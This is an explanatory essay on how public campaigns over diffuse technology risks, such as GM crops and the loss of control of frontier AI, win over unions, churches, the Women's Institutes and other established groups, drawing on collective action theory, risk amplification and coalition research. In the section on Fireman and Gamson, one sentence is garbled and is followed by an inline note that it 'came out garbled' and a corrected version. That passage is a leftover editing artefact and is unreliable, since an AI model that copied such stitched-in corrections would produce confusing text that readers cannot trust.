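# How public campaigns over a diffuse technology risk recruit mainstream civil society groups

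## What a diffuse technology risk is and why groups rarely form around it

A diffuse technology risk is a harm that a technology might cause across a whole population and that has no clearly identified victims yet. For the British public in the 1990s, one such risk was that genetically modified (GM) crops would damage the countryside. One today is that developers will lose control of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Concern about such a risk usually starts with a few scientists, writers or activists. It sometimes spreads to trade unions, churches, women's organisations, consumer bodies and rights groups, most of whose members had never thought of the technology as their business.

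Villagers living beside a waste dump know that it affects them. They can see the lorries and smell the tip, and they meet one another at the school gate. A named company owns the site, a planning committee will vote on a known date, and each household has a good deal to lose. A diffuse technology risk has none of these features. Nobody can identify the people who will suffer, experts disagree about whether anybody will, and any loss may come years later in an unexpected form.

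A diffuse risk can become concentrated. Once doctors can tell particular patients that a product made them ill, patients' associations and lawyers tend to get involved. The same technology can also cause both kinds of harm. A voice actor who loses work to a synthetic voice has a personal grievance and perhaps a union to take it to, but the chance of an AI system escaping human control threatens her no more than anyone else.

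People cannot see a diffuse risk for themselves, so somebody has to describe it to them. Sociologists use the word "frame" for an account of what the problem is, who is responsible and what should be done. In campaigns over new technologies, the proposed remedy is often a moratorium, which is a halt for a set time or until stated conditions are met. Campaigners tend to call it a freeze or a pause.

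A mainstream civil society group is an established organisation that has members or public standing and was founded for some purpose other than opposing the technology, such as a teachers' union, a church or a consumers' association. A group that activists set up to stop GM crops or pause AI does not count. It may do most of the work in a campaign, but because it exists to oppose the technology, its opposition is no evidence that concern has spread. Famous individuals do not count either, because a Nobel laureate who signs an open letter lends the campaign a name but commits no staff, money or members. Similarly, a union joins a campaign when its conference passes a motion, but not when its general secretary signs a letter in a private capacity.

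Most environmental organisations predate the technology in question, so on a strict reading they count as mainstream. But opposing hazardous technologies is close to their ordinary work, so an environmental group joining a campaign is weaker evidence of broad support than a church joining.

### The collective action problem

The usual explanation of why so few organisations form around a harm that threatens everybody comes from economics. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) argues that people who share an interest will not necessarily act together to further it, contrary to the common assumption. A lower level of risk is a collective good, meaning that everyone in the group benefits from it, including those who did nothing to bring it about. In a large group, one person's contribution makes no noticeable difference to the result, so rational, self-interested people each leave the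 work to others. Olson held that this remains true even when every member of the group agrees on both the aim and the method.

Suppose a reduction in risk is worth £10 to each person, and campaigning for it costs each campaigner £25 in time and fares. Someone who campaigned alone would end up £15 worse off even if their effort guaranteed success, so no one acts alone. Cutting the cost to £1 would not help much. If one more campaigner raised the chance of success by one in a million, that campaigner's expected gain would be a thousandth of a penny.

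Yet the reduction may be well worth having. It is worth £2 million to 200,000 people combined, and if 1,000 campaigners could secure it, their effort would cost £25,000 in total.

Now suppose that the same 200,000 people already belong to one organisation, say a trade union, and that its executive can add the issue to its existing work for £20,000. The money might pay for part of a policy officer's year and a briefing for branches. It comes to 10p a member. Success is worth £2 million to the membership, so the union breaks even if its involvement raises the chance of success by one percentage point. More generally:

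required rise in the chance of success = cost ÷ (number of members × value to each member)

A society with 20,000 members and the same bill would need a rise of ten percentage points, while the lone campaigner would need a rise of 250 points, which is impossible.

The union can act at little extra cost because it is already organised. Olson separated the direct cost of obtaining a collective good from the cost of organising people to obtain it, which covers communicating with them, bargaining over who pays, and creating and staffing a formal body. A new group has to meet a minimum of these organising costs before it achieves anything, and the minimum rises with the size of the group. A group that happens to "already be organized for some other purpose" meets these costs anyway.

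The union's own members face the same temptation to let others do the work, so its existence also needs explaining. Olson explained it by selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that individuals receive depending on whether they contribute. Unions could press employers to hire only union members. The American Medical Association offered doctors technical journals and help in defending malpractice suits. Political influence was then a by-product of organisations that people had joined for other reasons. Olson noted in a footnote a consequence that matters a good deal for campaigns over technology. Members who value the services have a reason to stay even when they dislike the organisation's politics, so its leaders have some freedom to take up causes that the members never asked for.

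The size of the opposing group matters too. Olson distinguished groups by whether a single member's contribution is noticeable. He called a group privileged if at least one member gains enough to pay for the whole collective good alone. The village may be a privileged group. If the dump would take £20,000 off the value of a house, an owner who spends £5,000 on a solicitor breaks even if this raises the chance of a refusal by 25 percentage points, whether or not the neighbours contribute. In an intermediate group, no member would pay for the whole good, but the group is small enough for members to notice whether others are contributing, and the good may or may not be provided. In a large or latent group, nobody notices whether any one member contributes, and the good isn't provided without selective incentives.

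Usually only a few firms develop a technology, and each has a lot to lose from a moratorium, so they are much better placed to organise than the public that bears the risk. Olson cited an index of lobbying in the United States in the late 1940s in which 825 of 1,247 organisations represented business. He thought consumers, taxpayers and the "multitudes with an interest in peace" were among the groups that had no lobby to match their size.

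### What the example leaves out

The £10 is the least reliable figure in the example. Residents of a village can estimate what a dump would do to their houses, but hardly anyone can say what a small reduction in a contested, unprecedented risk is worth, and many people will value it at nothing because they do not believe in the risk. The example also assumes that the executive can recognise a rise of one percentage point in the chance of success, when in practice the executive will be guessing. When campaigners approach an organisation, much of their work is trying to persuade it that both numbers are above zero.

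If the possible harm is a catastrophe, £10 may be far too low. Olson allowed that voluntary effort might be rational even in quite a large group if its members were working for a utopia, because they expect a benefit so large, perhaps infinite, that even a minuscule increase in its probability could outweigh their share of the cost. The same reasoning can apply to preventing a disaster, but it is weaker for someone who counts only her own life. If she values her survival at £2 million, a £25 effort has to improve her chances by one in 80,000 to be worthwhile, and very few people can expect one person's campaigning to do that. The effort is much easier to justify for people who also count everyone else's lives, which would fit a movement with a small, intensely committed core and little support around it.

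An organisation also commits more than money to a campaign. A union that takes up a remote risk has less attention to give to pay. Some of its members may work for the companies concerned, and a moratorium could leave them much worse off even if its average value is £10 a head. The organisation also risks its reputation if the danger turns out to be imaginary.

The example also leaves out other organisations. If a church, a consumer body and two other unions are already campaigning, this union's members will enjoy the lower risk whether or not it spends the £20,000. Large organisations can therefore leave the work to one another, just as individuals do. But there are few enough of them to notice who has joined, so they resemble Olson's intermediate group, whose members may or may not act together. Some organisations will join only once a certain number of others have, and that number is their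 joining threshold.

Fireman and Gamson (1977), in *Utilitarian Logic in the Resource Mobilization Perspective*, raised a more basic objection about motive. If selective incentives were what moved people, organisers would be wasting their time explaining why a cause was worthwhile. They should advertise the incentives instead, and they would usually lose, because their opponents have more to offer. Yet workers joined the first big American unions even though employers could hire, promote and sack them according to their attitude to the union, and could often call on the government for help. Fireman and Gamson attributed this mainly to solidarity, awareness of a common interest and the opportunity to act. They acknowledged that Olson had set out to explain long-standing unions and lobbies, and had not claimed to explain short-lived or more drastic protest.

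The objection seems right to me-too-small a degree for some organisations and decisive for others.

 That last sentence came out garbled and should read: The objection has more force for some organisations than for others.

Olson thought his theory gave little insight into religious and philanthropic lobbies. The Anti-Saloon League, which campaigned against alcohol in the United States, drew most of its support from Protestant churches. He could describe the League as a by-product of the churches' religious work, but he doubted that this was helpful because it ignored much of what motivates religious people. *The Logic of Collective Action and beyond* (Congleton, 2015) adds that politics, technology and culture also affect which groups stay latent, so the costs in the example can change. For instance, email has made it much cheaper to reach 200,000 members.

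### Recruiting whole organisations

Despite these objections, starting with people who are already organised is still an advantage. In 1973 the sociologist Anthony Oberschall called this bloc recruitment, in which whole organisations join a campaign instead of individuals joining one at a time. König (1999), in *Patterns of Movement Recruitment*, describes how it can work. Campaigners approach the leaders of organisations whose goals are close to their own, and a leader who joins brings along at least some of the members. The campaigners need one conversation instead of thousands, and the members hear the case from someone they already trust.

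Groups are especially hard to form when nobody can identify the victims. Campaigners against a local dump can knock on every door in the village, but a diffuse risk offers no list of sufferers to recruit from. Writers on social movements distinguish beneficiary constituents, who stand to gain from a movement's success, from conscience constituents, whom EBSCO's *Social Movement Theory* describes as outsiders with a moral alliance to the cause. A diffuse risk blurs this distinction because everyone would benefit from the movement's success, but hardly anyone feels like a beneficiary. Existing organisations already have members to contact. They can also speak for a recognisable group, such as farm workers or parents, and so show how a general danger affects particular people.

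People can also join a campaign individually rather than through bloc recruitment. In *Lonely in the Masses*, Walgrave and Verhulst (2007) used surveys of more than 8,000 protesters at 16 demonstrations in eight countries. They found that a considerable number at every demonstration had come alone or only with a partner or family. These people cared more about the issue than other marchers did and were much less likely to belong to the organisations behind the event. But most of the demonstrations concerned the Iraq war, which was in the news every day. A risk that has not yet harmed anyone seldom gets that much coverage without some sudden event. König also argues that some movements, such as New Age groups, do best among people who lack close ties, although his paper is largely conjecture.

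An organisation's decision to join also does not mean that its members will do anything. Walgrave and Verhulst cite earlier research in which fewer than 5 per cent of a movement's potential supporters went on to take concrete action. Olson observed that signing a petition takes so little effort that many people do not notice it, and an organisation's signature can take little more. A member organisation's depth of commitment is how much it gives, from a signature through staff and money to mobilising its own members. A campaign can have a long list of supporters that have committed very little. Joining can also do damage. König recounts how members of Students for a Democratic Society, an American student organisation of the 1960s, suspected the Progressive Labor Party of entering it to spread an ideology and poach recruits. The quarrel ended in the student organisation's destruction.

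A campaign that hopes to recruit mainstream groups must therefore define the problem before it can point to victims, then persuade an established organisation to join, and then hold the coalition together once its members discover how much they disagree about. At each step, campaigners also need an argument for acting before the evidence is available, and they most often appeal to precaution.

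## How early critics define the problem and how sudden events spread it

Before anyone can campaign against a danger that has not yet hurt anybody, somebody has to work out what the danger is. The political scientist Thomas Rochon called the small circles of thinkers who do this "critical communities". Their members notice a problem, analyse its causes and propose a remedy. They need not belong to the same organisation, but they know and argue with one another, and they often disagree about which cause matters most. Rochon distinguished them from networks of experts who help governments make existing policy work better, because a critical community thinks the policy is based on a mistake.

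The movement against genetically engineered crops had a critical community long before it had a following. Schurman and Munro (2006), in *Ideas, thinkers, and social networks*, traced it to the United States in the 1970s, soon after two Californian scientists worked out how to splice genes in 1973. Many people assume that it began in Europe in the 1990s, after a run of food scares. For some twenty years, the movement had few followers, little money, no powerful allies and no lasting major victory.

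Most early American critics had worked on older causes. Cary Fowler had studied world hunger and criticised the effect of new high-yielding crops on small farmers. Jack Doyle, an environmental advocate who worked on energy, noticed that oil companies were buying seed firms. Others had opposed the Vietnam War or nuclear power. Terri Goldberg, the first executive director of the Council for Responsible Genetics, recalled that they kept asking why nobody had questioned nuclear power and industrial chemicals early on, when it might have made a difference.

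The Council's earliest members were mostly academics, but they included Tony Mazzocchi, a leader of the oil, chemical and atomic workers' union, and Colin Gracey, an Episcopal chaplain, who both took part as individuals. Established organisations were slow to take up the issue. Schurman and Munro counted three American groups with at least one staff member working on agricultural biotechnology in the 1970s, fourteen in the 1980s and nearly thirty in the 1990s. The National Farmers Union and Consumers Union both began this work in 1989. One staff member is a modest commitment for a large organisation, and many of the other groups existed only to oppose the technology.

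### How the critics developed their ideas

Schurman and Munro drew on interviews with activists and on the books, reports and newsletters the activists produced. They identified four processes that together turned unease about gene splicing into a definite grievance.

The borrowed term "thinking work" refers to the early critics' research. Peter Wheale and Ruth McNally, two British academics, spent a year in the United States collecting technical papers, legal documents and defence records for their 1988 book. Doyle's *Altered Harvest* (1985) used data on patents and company takeovers to argue that a few corporations would come to control agriculture. The critics often reasoned by analogy, asking whether genetic engineering would follow the same course as pesticides or nuclear power.

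The critics also developed their ideas together. The Council's members met twice a year and invited outsiders to working groups before each meeting. One member, the biologist Stuart Newman, remembered learning about eugenics from disability rights campaigners. In the late 1980s a dozen activists used a grant from two small foundations to start meeting as the Biotechnology Working Group. Representatives of family-farm groups and the United Methodist Church later joined them. Ideas also crossed the Atlantic. In 1986 Benny Haerlin, a Green member of the European Parliament, visited Washington and met Linda Bullard, who introduced him to her employer, Jeremy Rifkin, the best-known American critic of genetic engineering. Haerlin went home, began working on biotechnology and hired Bullard about a year later.

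The critics' analysis also kept changing. In the mid-1970s they worried mainly about the safety of laboratory workers and the consequences if engineered organisms escaped. They turned to the ownership of seeds after the US Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that engineered microorganisms were patentable and a patent board extended the principle to plants in 1985. More specific concerns about health and the environment became prominent in the 1990s, when scientists from environmental organisations brought new data.

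Moral anger at corporate power led the activists to study the industry, and what they found made them angrier. Several believed they were working on a lost cause but felt obliged to act whatever the odds. This sense of obligation helps explain why anyone would work for decades toward a collective good with so little chance of success, a question Olson's theory leaves open.

### The argument about strategy

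Schurman and Munro used this history to criticize a common way of studying frames. Research that David Snow and his colleagues began in the 1980s portrays activists mainly as people who present an issue in whatever way will attract recruits. Schurman and Munro objected that this treats a frame as a marketing device and does not explain where the ideas came from. In the process they found, which they called "organic", the critics revised their analysis in response to changes in the science, the law and the industry, and kept doing so for years with hardly anyone to recruit.

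That is good evidence that the core activists were sincere, but weaker evidence about how they chose their words. The interviews for which Schurman and Munro gave dates took place between 2000 and early 2005, so some activists were describing events from 25 years earlier, and few people remember their own convictions as a recruitment strategy. Schurman and Munro also conceded that Snow and his colleagues had set out to explain how newcomers join rather than how leaders form their views.

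The two accounts fit different stages of the same campaign. Small circles developed the critique over many years, and larger organisations then picked the parts their own supporters would care about. European activists had particular success with arguments about risk and consumer rights. Linking a new issue to a cause an organisation already works on is called frame bridging, and it was easier because the early critique covered many issues. A development charity could take up seed ownership and a consumer body could take up labelling without either having to adopt the other's argument.

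A more serious limit of this history as evidence is that Schurman and Munro studied one movement that eventually grew, while acknowledging that many critical analyses never lead to a movement. A fair test would include critical communities that produced no movement. Their own case provides part of that test, because activists on both sides of the Atlantic shared much the same ideas, yet the movement gained a broad popular base only in Europe. Early critics were therefore not enough to create that base, even if they were necessary.

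### Brokers and the claims that laypeople cannot check

Church and union leaders are unlikely to read molecular biology, so if they take a position on GM crops, they usually rely on someone who claims to understand the technology. The political scientist Ronald Herring calls such people epistemic brokers in *Framing the GMO* (2010), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume on how movements spread. He says they work where local and global networks meet, selecting reports, putting them in context, vouching for them and passing them on, sometimes with a theory of their own.

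In *Epistemic brokerage in the bio-property narrative* (2010), Herring drew on the Indian dispute over GM cotton to propose five conditions under which brokers become powerful: networks carry their claims, professional staff speak for people who are not heard, the audience lives far from the events, claims take a lot of time or expertise to check, and everyone in the network trusts one another because they share the same values. He offered these as hypotheses and said that testing them would take much more than one country's experience.

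One of his examples began with reports that sheep in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh had died after grazing on cotton genetically modified to produce an insecticide. A local organisation, the Centre for Sustainable Agriculture, passed the reports to Mae-Wan Ho of the Institute of Science in Society in London. She linked them to allergies elsewhere in India and human deaths in the Philippines. In 2006 the Organic Consumers Association in Minnesota published the story for American readers. To check it, a reader would have had to find out who the Indian informants were and whether the insecticide can harm mammals, and most people would rather trust an organisation whose aims they share.

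The most successful of these stories concerned sterile seeds. In March 1998 an American cotton seed company, Delta and Pine Land, and the US Department of Agriculture obtained a patent on a method of making a crop's seeds infertile, so that farmers would have to buy new seed every year. Downing (2011), in *Narrative Exchange as Knowledge Transfer*, retells how the Rural Advancement Foundation International, a group that belonged to the original critical community, condemned the method in a press release that attracted little interest. The group then rewrote the release, calling the method "the Terminator" after the killer robot in the films. The name spread worldwide, and even companies and officials began to use it. The people who made this strategic choice of words had been studying seeds for twenty years.

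The claim changed as it spread, and campaigners in India said the Terminator gene was already in the GM cotton on trial there. Herring showed that this was false. No company had put the technology into any commercial crop, and Indian farmers later bred unauthorised GM cotton from fertile seed and planted it on millions of acres. In 1999 Monsanto, the American company that dominated the field, promised not to commercialise sterile seeds.

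Downing found the same belief in Dorset, in south-west England, where he did fieldwork in 2006 and 2007 among people involved in local and organic food. Many were convinced that all GM crops contained Terminator genes. A man at a food festival told him that a farmer's saved seed would not grow because the manufacturer had removed its ability to germinate. When Downing tried to persuade one informant that no such crops were being grown, the informant took him for an agent of a corrupt state and the interview ended.

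Other people in Dorset told Downing about Percy Schmeiser, a Canadian farmer whom Monsanto sued in 1998 after finding its patented oilseed rape in his fields. Canada's Supreme Court upheld the patent but awarded the company no damages. In Dorset the story had become a warning that any GM crop would contaminate neighbouring farms and expose their owners to prosecution. Rape pollen can travel up to three kilometres, by Downing's account, but many other crops behave differently, and patent law varies by country. Downing thought the story persuaded people partly because it left out such details. It gave them an innocent farmer and a villain, which is useful when a risk has no identified victims.

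Downing did his fieldwork years after the British controversy had peaked, among people already committed to local food. It is therefore better evidence of how technical claims circulate among sympathisers than of how a trade union or a church first heard of them.

Herring went further, arguing that the two sides wanted much the same things for farmers and the environment and differed mainly over facts. Others dispute this. *Antiscience Zealotry* (2018) attributes the controversy to differences in values, including how much evidence people want before accepting a claim. In *Why are NGOs sceptical of genome editing?*, Helliwell, Hartley and colleagues found that campaign organisations doubted how developers had defined the problem, whether the technology would solve it, and the developers' motives. One of the four authors worked for GM Freeze, a British campaign group, so she had a stake in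 the answer. Still, a critic who is wrong about the Terminator can be right that a few companies sell most of the seed. An organisation that joins because of a false story may later find its reputation at risk, even if it had better reasons to join.

### What a sudden event adds

Brokers mostly reach people who are already listening, but a trigger event can reach everyone else. A trigger event quickly raises public attention to a risk, whether or not the event is logically connected to that risk. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in March 1979, anti-nuclear activity in the surrounding region rose sharply. In 1981 the sociologist Edward Walsh wrote of "suddenly imposed grievances", meaning that the accident had immediately given residents a reason to protest, without years of persuasion.

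Even at Three Mile Island, Walsh recognised that the amount of activism in the region before the accident also mattered. Cable, Walsh and Warland (1988) later compared four local protest groups, using surveys, newsletters and fieldwork, and reported in *Differential Paths to Political Activism* that people had become involved by two separate paths. People living near Three Mile Island could also see the cooling towers and had good reason to think of themselves as victims, which put them in a different position from a shopper worried about an ingredient in bread.

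When people cannot see a danger, their response depends heavily on who tells them about it. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) sought to explain why hazards that experts consider minor sometimes cause great public concern and economic damage. In their model, an event or finding sends out a signal, which people and organisations process, and can change, before passing it on. These "amplification stations" include the scientists who announce a risk, the news media, cultural groups and networks of friends.

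Society's response amplifies the risk again. When people change their behaviour, for example by refusing to buy a product, there are secondary effects on firms, regulators or other technologies. Kasperson (2012), in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, stressed that these effects can spread far beyond the original event, and that groups can also make a risk seem smaller.

After the reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, the German authorities at Kehl on the Rhine forbade children to play on the grass, and farmers left their lettuces in the ground. Across the bridge in France, where the signs of danger were almost the same, officials declared very similar lettuces harmless.

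The model is useful for following a scare from one stage to the next, but it is hard to refute because it allows for both growing and shrinking concern. A related study, *Social amplification of risk: the media and public response*, made it more specific by analysing 128 hazard events. Media coverage and public perception substantially affected the size of the social and economic consequences. But the amplification also varied systematically with the characteristics of the hazard, so the press could not turn just any hazard into a crisis.

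### A test from Chernobyl

If sudden grievances alone caused protest, the same event should produce similar protest in similar countries. Koopmans and Duyvendak (1995), in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, tested this for Chernobyl by counting the anti-nuclear protests reported in one national newspaper each from Germany, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland.

Only Germany had a dramatic increase in protests. Switzerland had a few large demonstrations, France had slightly more protests but no significant rise in attendance, and nothing changed in the Netherlands. Radiation levels don't explain the pattern. Germany and Switzerland both received intermediate average doses but reacted differently, and parts of France, which was lightly affected overall, recorded up to four hundred times the normal level.

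The state of each movement explains much more. Less than a month before the accident, 80,000 people had demonstrated against a nuclear reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria. The German movement therefore had a building site to oppose, organisers and public attention. The Dutch movement had largely stopped campaigning after a defeat in 1981. The government was about to choose sites for two new power stations, which might have revived the movement, but ministers facing an election quickly postponed the decision. Only a few dozen people came to the rallies that followed.

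Koopmans and Duyvendak thought that German protest might have grown less without the accident. As a trigger event, it amplified existing protest but had almost no effect where there had been almost no protest before.

Koopmans and Duyvendak's evidence on public opinion is less clear than their evidence on protest. They used Eurobarometer, the European Commission's series of opinion surveys, to compare the share of people who found the risks of nuclear power unacceptable with the share who found it worthwhile. Between 1978 and 1987, the balance moved 70 percentage points against nuclear power in Italy and 52 points in Denmark, but 5 points in its favour in France. Italy and Denmark ended up with no nuclear power, while France built slightly more than it had planned. Koopmans and Duyvendak inferred that opinion had followed the movements' victories and defeats, because people stop regarding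 something as a problem once they cannot change it.

The Chernobyl accident happened between the two surveys. Italy received one of the highest average radiation doses in Western Europe, so fear of radiation may explain some of the change there. It is a poor explanation for the change in Denmark, where doses were low.

### Europe from 1996 to 1999

Three events within a year put food and genetics in the European news. In March 1996 the British government acknowledged a probable link between BSE (mad cow disease) and a fatal brain disease in humans. That autumn the first large shipments of GM soya arrived from the United States, mixed with ordinary soya and unlabelled. In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell.

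Of these, only the soya had anything to do with GM food, and nobody had fallen ill from it. BSE was the closest to a suddenly imposed grievance, since millions of people had eaten beef that ministers had told them was safe. That gave them a reason to doubt the next official assurance, though no information about soya. Dolly was not food and had no foreign genes, so if she affected opinion about GM crops, it was probably by making all biotechnology seem to be moving faster than anyone had agreed to.

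The soya shipments fit the amplification model well. The signal was the arrival of an ingredient that shoppers could neither see nor avoid. Greenpeace blockaded the ports and described the mixing as a devious attempt to impose the technology on Europe. Newspapers took up the story, and many consumers then turned away from GM food. The secondary effects included labelling laws and a several-year halt to European approvals of new GM crops. Schurman and Munro point out that by 2001, three of the industry's biggest firms had tried to sell their farming businesses.

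Greenpeace had prepared its response. In 1996 it put fifteen full-time campaigners on the issue, coordinated by Benny Haerlin, who had worked on biotechnology since visiting Washington ten years earlier. Cargoes of soya cross the Atlantic all the time. This one became an event largely because the opposition existed before it arrived, and Greenpeace was ready with an argument that the critical community had spent two decades preparing.

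BSE is different because campaigners had no part in causing it. It came in the same year that Greenpeace launched its campaign, so it may have influenced both that decision and the public's reaction. Other food scares followed, including dioxin in chicken feed and contaminated Coca-Cola. Schurman and Munro argue in *Activism and the new agricultural biotechnologies* that the industry also helped its opponents by overselling its products and marketing them aggressively, which outraged activists and gave them room to act.

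Opinion surveys cannot separate these influences. Support for GM food fell in most member states between the Eurobarometer biotechnology surveys of autumn 1996 and late 1999. But the BSE crisis began about six months before the first survey, so the comparison has no baseline from before the crisis. The later fall could reflect any combination of Dolly, the soya campaign, the other food scares and three years of press coverage. A fall in support also would not show that any organisation had joined the campaign because its members had changed their minds.

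The German Greens, Greenpeace in Switzerland, the British Genetics Forum and the farm animal charity Compassion in World Farming were among the first European groups to take an interest in genetic modification, well before GM soya arrived. The Genetics Forum was a coalition, eventually of 31 groups, and received money from a large environmental foundation as the controversy grew. These organisations could answer journalists' questions and supply speakers to churches and women's groups that asked for them. A British coalition for a freeze on GM crops later came out of these well-informed circles.

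The events helped groups that were already prepared, probably a great deal, since twenty years of preparation without a comparable shock had left the movement small. The American experience suggests that even preparation and a shock together may not be enough. In 1999 a widely reported experiment appeared to show that pollen from GM maize could kill monarch butterfly caterpillars. Activists, who had started a large advertising campaign the year before, began wearing butterfly wings at demonstrations. They won a lot of publicity, but no mass following like the one in Europe. Schurman and Munro attribute the difference to the two continents' institutions, cultures and politics, including the established European organisations that were willing to take up the issue.

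## How an established organisation decides to join a campaign

Campaigners usually get their first hearing at a large organisation through someone who knows both groups, such as a branch officer who also goes to the campaign's meetings. Sociologists call these people bridge builders. Van Dyke and Amos (2017) reviewed research on how organisations form coalitions in *Social movement coalitions* and concluded that the importance of bridge builders "cannot be overstated". In one study they cite, past collaborations and the social connections of five activists explained which organisations joined Win Without War, an American coalition against the Iraq war. In another, feminist organisations in Berlin never allied with striking day-care workers, partly because nobody in those organisations could make the strikers' case.

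A bridge builder can arrange a meeting with an organisation but can seldom commit it to the campaign. The organisation's rules determine who can, and they also affect how long the campaign waits for an answer and how much that answer is worth.

### A request to the Women's Institutes

The National Federation of Women's Institutes (NFWI), which supported the British freeze on GM crops, has more than 180,000 members in local institutes (WIs) across England, Wales and the Islands. The NFWI's *Resolution Submission Guidance* (2025) requires every campaign to start from a resolution that members adopt at the annual meeting, so staff cannot add the federation's name to a new cause on their own.

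If a campaigner for a moratorium had approached a WI member in June 2025, the member would first have had to check the list of past resolutions, which goes back to 1918, to make sure none covered the subject. She would then have needed the support of a simple majority in her own WI. Next, her regional federation would have checked that the wording was clear, that the NFWI had no existing mandate on the issue and that the proposal did not conflict with the charity's objects. The federation could not have rejected the proposal simply because it disliked the aim. The NFWI's *Resolution timetable 2025/26* gave 8 September as the last day for submissions.

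On 2 October, delegates from the federations and the membership chose a shortlist. Brixham WI's *Resolution short list for 2026* (2025) lists five resolutions. Staff advise at this stage, but the NFWI does not control the choice. Over the winter, each member could select the resolution she supported most. In *The resolution selection results are in!*, the NFWI reported 91,998 selections, more than 70 per cent of them for accessible public toilets or women's homelessness. The trustees sent both to the annual meeting. Each WI then had two months before the vote on 4 June 2026 to instruct its delegate or leave her to decide after hearing the speeches.

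A campaigner using the ordinary resolution process of the National Federation of Women's Institutes (NFWI) would have waited a year for an answer. A trigger event in mid-September 2025 would have come too late for the ordinary deadline, and the next ordinary vote would be in June 2027 if the calendar stayed the same. However, the NFWI also accepted urgency resolutions, a quicker route, until 4 May, a month before the meeting.

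A resolution's wording can also be an obstacle. One of the NFWI's examples of an unsuitable resolution states only a belief that Britain should grow no GM crops without proof of their safety. The NFWI rejects it because it does not call on anybody to act. The proposer could easily fix this, for instance by calling on the government to suspend approvals, but would have to decide who should act and what they should do.

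The criteria for a strong resolution include a realistic objective, credible information, the chance to work with other organisations, and publicity that could attract new members. A campaign about a diffuse technology risk may offer partners and publicity, but it will have more trouble showing that its information is credible if experts disagree. It also has to compete with subjects that every member has an opinion about, such as public toilets.

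### How trade unions decide

Unions often let their executives act between conferences, so they can respond to a campaign sooner. In UNISON, the public service union, the regions, the national executive and groups representing particular sections of members choose which motions get priority, as UNISON Northern Ireland explained to its delegates in 2025. Motions that the conference has no time for go to the executive. One of these in 2022 concerned long COVID. In the booklet of referred motions, UNISON's *2022 National Delegate Conference* (2022), the executive reported that it had already signed up to a related campaign for better sick pay with the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions.

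UNISON's decision to support proportional representation in the same year involved its members more. They had given the motion priority, and delegates debated it and passed it by a show of hands too clear to need a formal count. LabourList (2022) reported in *UNISON vote to back PR hailed as "huge boost"* that four other unions affiliated to the Labour Party already supported electoral reform. The coordinator of a campaign for reform publicly welcomed the vote that afternoon. With such an announcement, a campaign thanks the new member and also shows hesitant organisations that they would not be joining alone.

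A union can then take its cause to the TUC's annual Congress, where the demand may change. The TUC's *Congress 2026 Provisional Agenda* (2026) describes how a committee can ask unions with similar motions to merge them into a composite. One composite that Congress carried, *C11 AI and the future world of work, including finance sector*, combined two motions and an amendment. It welcomes the opportunities AI offers and also asks for safeguards. If only one of the merging unions wants a moratorium, it may have to settle for something weaker.

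Leaders keep some influence even where members have the final vote. The TUC's transcript of its 2025 Congress, *The 157th Annual Trades Union Congress* (2025), records that the General Council supported one composite motion "with explanation" and had the general secretary explain its position. The National Trust's *Procedure for members' resolutions* allows the conservation charity's trustees to recommend how members should vote on a members' resolution.

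A later vote can also undo the decision. In 2025 the University and College Union (UCU) persuaded the Trades Union Congress (TUC) to drop its three-year-old policy of supporting higher military spending. Turner (2025) wrote in *TUC Congress calls for Wages not Weapons* that UCU ran its own campaign for votes beforehand. The Stop the War Coalition reported in *Vote reverses existing policy after powerful debate* that only three unions spoke against the motion. Both accounts come from groups that wanted this result, and Turner chairs the London branch of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament.

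### Reasons to join and reasons to refuse

An executive normally asks first whether the campaign relates to the organisation's purpose. For a charity, this is also a legal question. In England and Wales, a charity may campaign to change the law or government policy only if doing so furthers its own charitable purposes, and it may not support a political party. The NFWI's objects include health and sustainable development, so a resolution on GM crops fits them easily. A charity with narrower objects, such as a donkey sanctuary, would find it harder to justify campaigning on GM crops.

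Unions have more freedom, although their rules limit what they can spend money on. The *Local Rules* (2018) of LSE UCU, the union's branch at the London School of Economics, require money for party politics to come from a national fund that members can opt out of. The branch may donate to other bodies whose aims are consistent with its own, so it can fund an issue campaign that shares its aims, but only if the campaign doesn't back candidates in elections.

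An organisation may also join because its members demand it, and if it ignores them it may lose members or face a revolt at its conference. But members rarely ask for action on a diffuse risk until somebody has told them about it, so the executive may have to guess whether they would approve of joining.

An organisation is more likely to join a campaign if similar organisations already have. It can take their membership as a sign that somebody competent has examined the claims, and it would share any embarrassment with them. *Threshold models of social influence* (2009), a review chapter about individuals, adds that people judge a cause's chances partly by how many others have joined. A campaign can also offer resources that an organisation lacks. Van Dyke and Amos describe a coalition in Los Angeles to which Korean immigrants brought more money and African Americans more experience of organising.

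A lack of staff time is probably the most common reason to refuse, because even a large organisation can run only a few campaigns well. When two resolutions went forward in 2026, the NFWI proposed that if both passed, the one on toilets would become a local-only campaign. It cited the capacity of WIs and federations, according to Brixham WI (2026), and planned to offer outline guidance and point members to relevant organisations. A third campaign, about a technology that had not yet harmed anyone, would have had lower priority than these two.

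Joining can also offend existing allies. Feminists for Life, an American group that opposes abortion, had worked with the National Organization for Women on equal rights and domestic violence. Van Dyke and Amos recount that after the Supreme Court's 1973 ruling in *Roe v. Wade* made abortion a central feminist issue, the group had increasing difficulty finding partners. If a consumer body calls for a halt to a technology, officials may likewise stop inviting it to meetings about product standards, or a company may stop funding its research. Its reputation will suffer most if the alarm turns out to be false.

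A smaller organisation may worry about losing control of a campaign to well-resourced partners, which can help it succeed but may also change what it is about. The Ogoni people of the Niger Delta won the help of Greenpeace, the Sierra Club and Amnesty International partly by emphasising environmental damage and economic exploitation and playing down their main aim, indigenous rights and autonomy.

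These lists do not show how much each consideration matters. Van Dyke and Amos acknowledged in an endnote that sociologists had not fully worked out the benefits and drawbacks of coalition work, and executives who decline to join often give whichever reason is most polite.

### What research on coalitions supports

Van Dyke and Amos identified five factors that are critical to forming coalitions: social ties, resources, the way each organisation is structured, how well the organisations' beliefs and identities match, and the political environment.

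The findings about structure are encouraging for campaigns that want to recruit mainstream groups. Organisations that work on several issues enter coalitions more readily, as do those with professional leaders and a clear division of labour. A large union can send its policy officer to meetings, which is harder for a collective in which everybody shares every decision.

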